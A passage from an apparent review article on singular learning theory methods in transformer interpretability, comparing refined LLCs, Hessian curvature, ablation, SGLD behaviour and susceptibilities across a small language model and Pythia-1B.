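1. Run the model with the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of 1:5.
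2. Run the model again with all its heads intact.
3. In this second run, replace only the output of 1:5 with the saved one.

Any rise in loss then comes from 1:5 no longer receiving normal input from the layer 0 multigram heads. On nested parentheses, the loss rose from about the point in training when the change in roles should have occurred. On parentheses without nesting, the procedure also raised the loss during LM4, but it had little effect by the end of training. Ablating 1:5 itself sharply raised the loss, so the head was important for closing parentheses. These results suggest that 1:5 can handle simple parentheses almost alone but needs input from layer 0 when they are nested.

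The weights themselves provided another check. The K-composition score measures how strongly the keys of a later head read from the directions that an earlier head writes to:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the product of the earlier head's value and output weights, $W_{QK}$ is the product of the later head's query and key weights, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This score fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4 between multigram heads in the two layers. Each layer 0 head's scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads rose together. Meanwhile, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall.

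Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit. They believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. Path patching gives the best evidence for it because it changes the proposed route directly, whereas a composition score shows only that one head could read what another writes. But Wang and colleagues ablated all the layer 0 multigram heads together, so the test doesn't show which of them 1:5 depends on. It also doesn't cover the other layer 1 multigram heads, where the evidence is mainly composition scores and examples such as "ago".

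In this case, the refined LLC mainly showed researchers where to look. Jesse Hoogland, a co-author, similarly told Filan (2024), in episode *38.2* of the podcast AXRP, that the apparent movement of information between layers can prompt an investigation, in which researchers then use ablations and composition scores to verify the cooperation. Hoogland also said, "We still don't fully understand this model".

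### What recurred in other training runs

Each of the three extra models had one current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the remaining heads appeared to be multigram heads. Two of the models had only one induction head, so the split between two induction heads on code could recur only in the other model.

Some runs also lacked LM3, meaning the whole network's LLC never fell at that point, although Hoogland and colleagues had found this stage in all of their reruns. The decline of the multigram heads after LM2 was more consistent than LM3, which it might help explain.

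Wang and colleagues then assigned the heads of the new models to the clusters from the original run. Most heads fell into the cluster for their type, even though heads of the same type often occupied different positions in different models. In layer 0, one model's previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster, and in another model no choice of clusters separated the current-token head from the others. These assignments are better evidence than the original clustering because the new curves were not used to form the clusters, but they cover only four models with the same architecture and training data.

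### List-sorting transformers

A simpler task makes it easier to see what heads do when a complexity measure falls. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They tracked the whole model's LLC and compared it with the heads' weight matrices, which directly show which numbers each head copies.

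In the standard two-head model, the LLC rose quickly as the model learned to sort. For a while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell while the model continued to sort well. The fall does not depend on weight decay, an explicit penalty for large weights. The same thing happened without it, although the heads divided the numbers less cleanly.

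This result supports the idea that heads can specialize by becoming simpler, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret some of the falls in their curves. But Urdshals and Urdshals computed one coefficient for the whole model, so their result doesn't test refined LLCs. They also saw a slight fall in a model with only one head, which can't divide work between heads, so specialization may not explain all of the fall in the two-head model.

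Their study goes further in showing how data shape heads, because they changed the training data. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were about 4.7 apart on average, the heads divided the numbers between them. When the lists were selected to have an average gap of about 2.2, one head copied all the numbers while the other partly counteracted it. The variance of the gaps also mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have shaped head 1:6, but all four of their models trained on the same distribution. Training the same architecture with less code would test this more directly.

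### The search for an independent replication

No group outside the original team appears to have repeated the clustering of heads by their refined LLC curves. The closest related results come from some of the same researchers and use the same small architecture. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated multigram heads from induction heads using susceptibilities, which measure how a head responds to small changes in the data. Three of its four authors had worked on the 2024 paper. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) covers the same model and three others from different seeds, but it takes the original model's previous-token, current-token and induction labels from the earlier work.

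Ji and colleagues ran the nearest outside test on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. They used interventions to identify 26 components involved in matching brackets, then measured the local geometry of all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints. The components' curvature mostly rose and fell together. Across checkpoints, the median rank correlation between pairs of components was 0.91 for curvature, compared with 0.47 for the effects of ablation.

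Curves for separate components in larger models may therefore mainly reflect a trend across the whole network. But Ji and colleagues ran a different experiment. Their curves show the Fisher trace, a measure of total curvature, on synthetic strings of brackets, and they did not cluster the curves by type. A rank correlation also ignores differences in height between curves, which helped distinguish the heads in the small transformer.

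## How refined coefficients differ from curvature, ablation effects and susceptibilities

Refined LLCs are hard to estimate, so they are worth computing only if they provide information about a head that simpler measures don't provide. Two simpler measures are the curvature of the loss in the head's weights and the rise in loss after ablating the head. Wang and colleagues computed both for the small transformer, and Ji and colleagues compared them with LLC estimates in a much larger model.

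### Curvature and ablation in the small transformer

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the total curvature over all directions. Wang and colleagues estimated the trace for each head by averaging $v^\top H v$ over 50 random vectors $v$ with entries $+1$ or $-1$. This takes about as much computation as estimating an LLC, but the settings are much easier to choose.

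For the whole network, the trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. For single heads, the trace distinguished the current-token head, and the layer 0 multigram heads shared a peak. In layer 1, induction head 1:6 looked much like the multigram heads, and only 1:7 stood out, with a later peak. Head 1:6 had a second peak, but the curves were so noisy that it could be a real change or an artifact. On code, the curves were too noisy to interpret, although this may be a fault of the method, since some earlier runs with less compute were less noisy.

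The rank of the Hessian, which counts the curved directions, is closer to the LLC in theory, because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. But estimating the rank requires choosing a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold and one that adapted during training. The two thresholds gave different curves, and neither curve clearly showed the stages.

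They argue that the partial agreement between the trace and the refined LLC is informative. The trace uses second derivatives at one point and the sampler uses losses at many points, so the two are less likely to share errors. But the quadratic formula also predicts some agreement. At the 2024 settings, low-curvature directions together contribute about $n\beta/(2\gamma) = 0.075$ times their total curvature to the estimate. The estimate can differ from a rescaled trace only where the curvature is not small compared with $\gamma/(n\beta) \approx 6.7$, where the loss is not quadratic, or where the sampler is inaccurate.

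Wang and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another text (resampling). Resampling separated the types of head most clearly. At the end of training, its scores put the heads in almost the same order as the refined LLCs did, and the Hessian traces gave a similar order. Resampling would therefore have ranked the trained model's heads nearly as well as the refined LLCs, with less computation.

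The curves over training differ more. Ablation showed that head 0:0 behaved unlike the other layer 0 multigram heads for most of training, which fits its early attention to spaces. The refined LLCs distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly than ablation did. These comparisons cover only sixteen heads, so they don't show which measure is better in general.

### An independent test on Pythia-1B

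Ji and colleagues quantified the comparison. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. The model had to predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets of four types. The final model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. When choosing only among the four closing brackets, it was right 86% of the time.

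To identify the circuit without using geometry, they ablated every component in turn, and also restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct bracket. They used further tests, including path patching, to assign roles to 26 components, such as encoding the current token, tracking open brackets and choosing the matching closing bracket. Removing the 24 dimensions that tracked open brackets from the components that write them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 dimensions left it at about 58% to 63%.

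For the geometry, Ji and colleagues used the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. They displaced a component's weights by $rz$, where $z$ is a random Gaussian direction and the radius $r$ is in units of the typical size of the weights in each matrix. The average divergence is then

$$\mathbb{E}[K(rz)] = r^2 A + r^4 B + \dots$$

This expansion and the quadratic formula give three measures of a component:

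- **The Fisher trace**, $A$, is half the total curvature of the divergence.
- **The quartic coefficient**, $B$, describes how the loss departs from a parabola. For $K = \frac{1}{2}u^2 + cu^4$, $A$ is $1/2$ whatever the value of $c$, and $B$ is $3c$.
- **The large-temperature count** is the quadratic formula evaluated at a high inverse temperature. With $\tau$ for $n\beta$ and $1/r^2$ for $\gamma$, every direction with a curvature well above $1/(\tau r^2)$ contributes about one half. At low $\tau r^2$ the same formula is proportional to the Fisher trace.

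They measured all three where the model's predictions had barely changed. Among other limits, a displacement could change the average loss by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points. In this region, the quartic term made up only about 0.03% of the estimate at $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, so the estimate was almost entirely curvature. The count also kept growing, by about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ up to $10^6$, because the curvatures have no gap between constrained and free directions. These measurements did not reach the limiting coefficient, which may contain more than curvature.

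### Which measures follow the effects of ablation

Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's geometry and its ablation effect change at the same time. The ablation effect is the divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero. For each component, they ranked the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlated the remainders. The table gives the median of these partial rank correlations. It also includes the gain curvature, the curvature of the divergence as the component's whole output is scaled up or down. For the count and the gain curvature, the correlation also controls for the Fisher trace.

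| Measure | Own ablation effect, all 144 | Own effect, 26 in the circuit | Own effect, other 118 | Median ablation effect of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace correlates barely more strongly with a component's own ablation effect than with the median effect across the model, so most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a shared trend. Part of it is specific to the component, because the correlation with a randomly chosen other component's effect was only 0.26.

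The count is more specific to each component but hardly follows the growth of the components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that these components grow by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the total curvature but adds few new directions to the count. The distinction between constraint and effect size in the Gaussian example also appears here, in a trained language model.

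Gain curvature has by far the highest correlation with ablation effects, but slightly scaling a component's output is already a small ablation. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for gain curvature, the Fisher trace's correlation with ablation effects fell to 0.07. Predicting the effect of removing a component therefore requires only the curvature in the direction that scales its output.

They also built hybrid models, with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, to measure how much different parts of the network contributed to changes in the Fisher trace. For 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes. Earlier layers, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mainly later layers, for 44%. When the trace rose late in training, the changed input accounted for the whole rise, and the changes to the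 component's own weights would have lowered it. A head's refined LLC can likewise rise even if its own weights stay the same, because freezing the other weights at each checkpoint does not remove their influence.

Groups of heads were harder to detect. The eight heads in Pythia's first layer partly substitute for one another. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating each alone summed to 0.08. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03). For pairs of circuit components, a measure of how scaling one output changes the response to scaling the other correlated weakly with the non-additive part of joint ablation (0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs).

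At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated the LLC of every component by sampling, using a method that accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the draws follow the intended distribution. The rank correlation between these estimates and the ablation effects was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, the natural-text correlation was slightly negative. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so these comparisons effectively test how well curvature tracks ablation effects.

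The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets to score, against 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for that text. The result also depends on how displacement is measured. When they moved all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlations became 0.86 and 0.56. Rescaling the weights cannot change the limiting coefficient, so this dependence comes from the finite settings of the estimate. The study covers only one model and one synthetic task. A second batch of strings gave similar results for 33 of the components, which makes it unlikely that the result was due to chance in the choice of inputs but doesn't show that other circuits would behave the same way.

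### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues avoided SGLD for these comparisons because they found that its chains leave the neighbourhood they are meant to measure. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with the localization strength set to $\gamma = 100$, as in a standard library for LLC estimation. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by 3.0 or 6.9 times their usual size, depending on the step size. No chain ended in the region where predictions were nearly intact.

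The noise causes most of this movement. After $s$ steps of size $\epsilon$, a weakly pulled weight has moved by about $\sqrt{\epsilon s}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 160 steps, this is 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B.

Strengthening the localization term doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the displacement to about 5% of the usual weight size took a $\gamma$ of around 700,000. The loss then hardly affected the chain, which sampled the localization term's Gaussian distribution around the checkpoint. Averaging the divergence over that distribution gives a multiple of the Fisher trace, so the sampler would be a computationally intensive way to measure curvature.

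At the standard settings, between 21 and 24 of the 24 estimates were also negative, because the chains improved the model's predictions on the bracket strings. These chains used the next-token loss on synthetic strings, which a pretrained model has not minimized, so the problem may be less severe on ordinary text. The displacement is the more general objection. At the 2024 settings, a weight that the loss does not constrain would move by about $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. Whether that is too far depends on the size of the weights in the small transformer, so the Pythia-1B result alone does not invalidate the earlier curves.

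A chain that moves too far can still produce useful estimates. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint with a much weaker pull, and the weights again moved by several times their size. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing. The components' estimates still tracked when in training the model learned the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which Ji and colleagues measured with a probe, a linear map fitted to predict that distance from the model's internal activations.

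The SGLD estimates had a median partial rank correlation of 0.46 with the probe's accuracy. The correlations for the local measures were much lower, at 0.09 for the count, 0.06 for the quartic coefficient and $-0.23$ for the Fisher trace. However, the correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the SGLD estimates follow the broad course of learning but not its individual steps. The 0.46 also comes from the weak settings of this sweep and may not hold at the standard ones.

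Ji and colleagues connect this signal to the shape of the loss beyond its curvature, because the quartic coefficient correlated with the SGLD estimates at 0.50 after they controlled for the Fisher trace. They regard the signal as a trend shared across the model that does not reveal a component's role. By their account, then, the estimates that contain more than curvature come from sampling that has left the neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

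### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC gives one number for a head on a whole dataset, so it can't show which tokens are responsible for that number. Baker and colleagues use susceptibilities to trace a head's response to new data down to single tokens.

Let $\phi(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ be the excess loss on the training distribution when only the head's weights vary. Now replace a small share $h$ of the training distribution with other data, such as code, on which the loss is $L'$. The local posterior shifts, and the average of $\phi$ shifts with it. The susceptibility is the rate of this shift:

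$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta} \frac{d}{dh} \mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\; L' - L)$$

The covariance appears because adding a share $h$ of code multiplies the probability of each weight setting by a factor proportional to $\exp(-n\beta h (L' - L))$. This raises the probability of settings that do relatively well on code. If those settings also tend to have a high excess loss on the training data, the average of $\phi$ rises and $\chi$ is positive. One can therefore estimate the response from samples drawn using the original data, without sampling again for each new dataset.

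Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The weight-refined estimate is $n\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, so $(n\beta)^2\chi$ is the rate at which the estimate changes when the posterior shifts but $\phi$ stays fixed. In a data-refined LLC, the loss inside the average also changes, which adds a term to the derivative. A head's susceptibility to code is therefore not simply the difference between its coefficients on code and on the Pile.

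To get a susceptibility for a single token, one replaces $L'$ with the loss on that token in its context. Averaging these values over a dataset gives the susceptibility to the dataset. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over tokens and interpret the sign of what remains:

- A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make this token less likely. The head appears to help predict the token, which they call expression.
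- A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely. The head appears to work against the token, which they call suppression.

A refined LLC cannot separate the tokens a head supports from those it opposes. Per-token susceptibilities had very little correlation with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so they do not simply repeat what ablation measures.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the small transformer on 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They arranged the results in a table with tokens as rows and heads as columns, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. In layer 1, the first pattern accounted for 99.1% of the variance and was nearly the same for every head. It mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

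The second pattern separated the induction circuit (the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head) from the multigram heads. It also separated tokens in induction patterns from word endings. The pattern accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in layer 1, but the same division of heads appeared in all four training runs, which is good evidence that it is real. A third, weaker pattern included the three bracket-matching heads, but less cleanly.

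The formula used to estimate the covariance may contribute to the dominant first pattern. Its average of $L' - L$ comes from draws in which all the network's weights vary, while its other averages come from draws in which only the head's weights vary. For a given token, the first average is the same for every head, so it adds a shared pattern to all the columns.

Susceptibilities also depend on SGLD, with settings close to those used in 2024, so the concern about how far the chains move applies to them too. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings is poorly understood. They also caution against comparing the sizes of susceptibilities to different datasets, since a shift toward very different data can produce a larger response just because the shift is larger.

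Each component needs its own chains, but the method is affordable for larger models. Baker and colleagues report that one checkpoint costs about \$2,000 for all 384 heads of a 410-million-weight Pythia model and about \$5,000 for a 1.4-billion-weight one. They do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal the more complex structure of such models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters of susceptibilities.

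Researchers have also used susceptibilities to choose data that will change a model in a desired way, which Wang and Murfet (2026) call patterning in *Patterning: The Dual of Interpretability*. If susceptibilities predict how each component responds to a shift in the data, researchers can look for the reweighting whose predicted response is closest to the one they want. Ji and colleagues cite *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which applies patterning to a reward model with 9 billion weights and aims to remove biases from it. Reward models score the answers of other language models during training, so their biases can pass to the models they help train.
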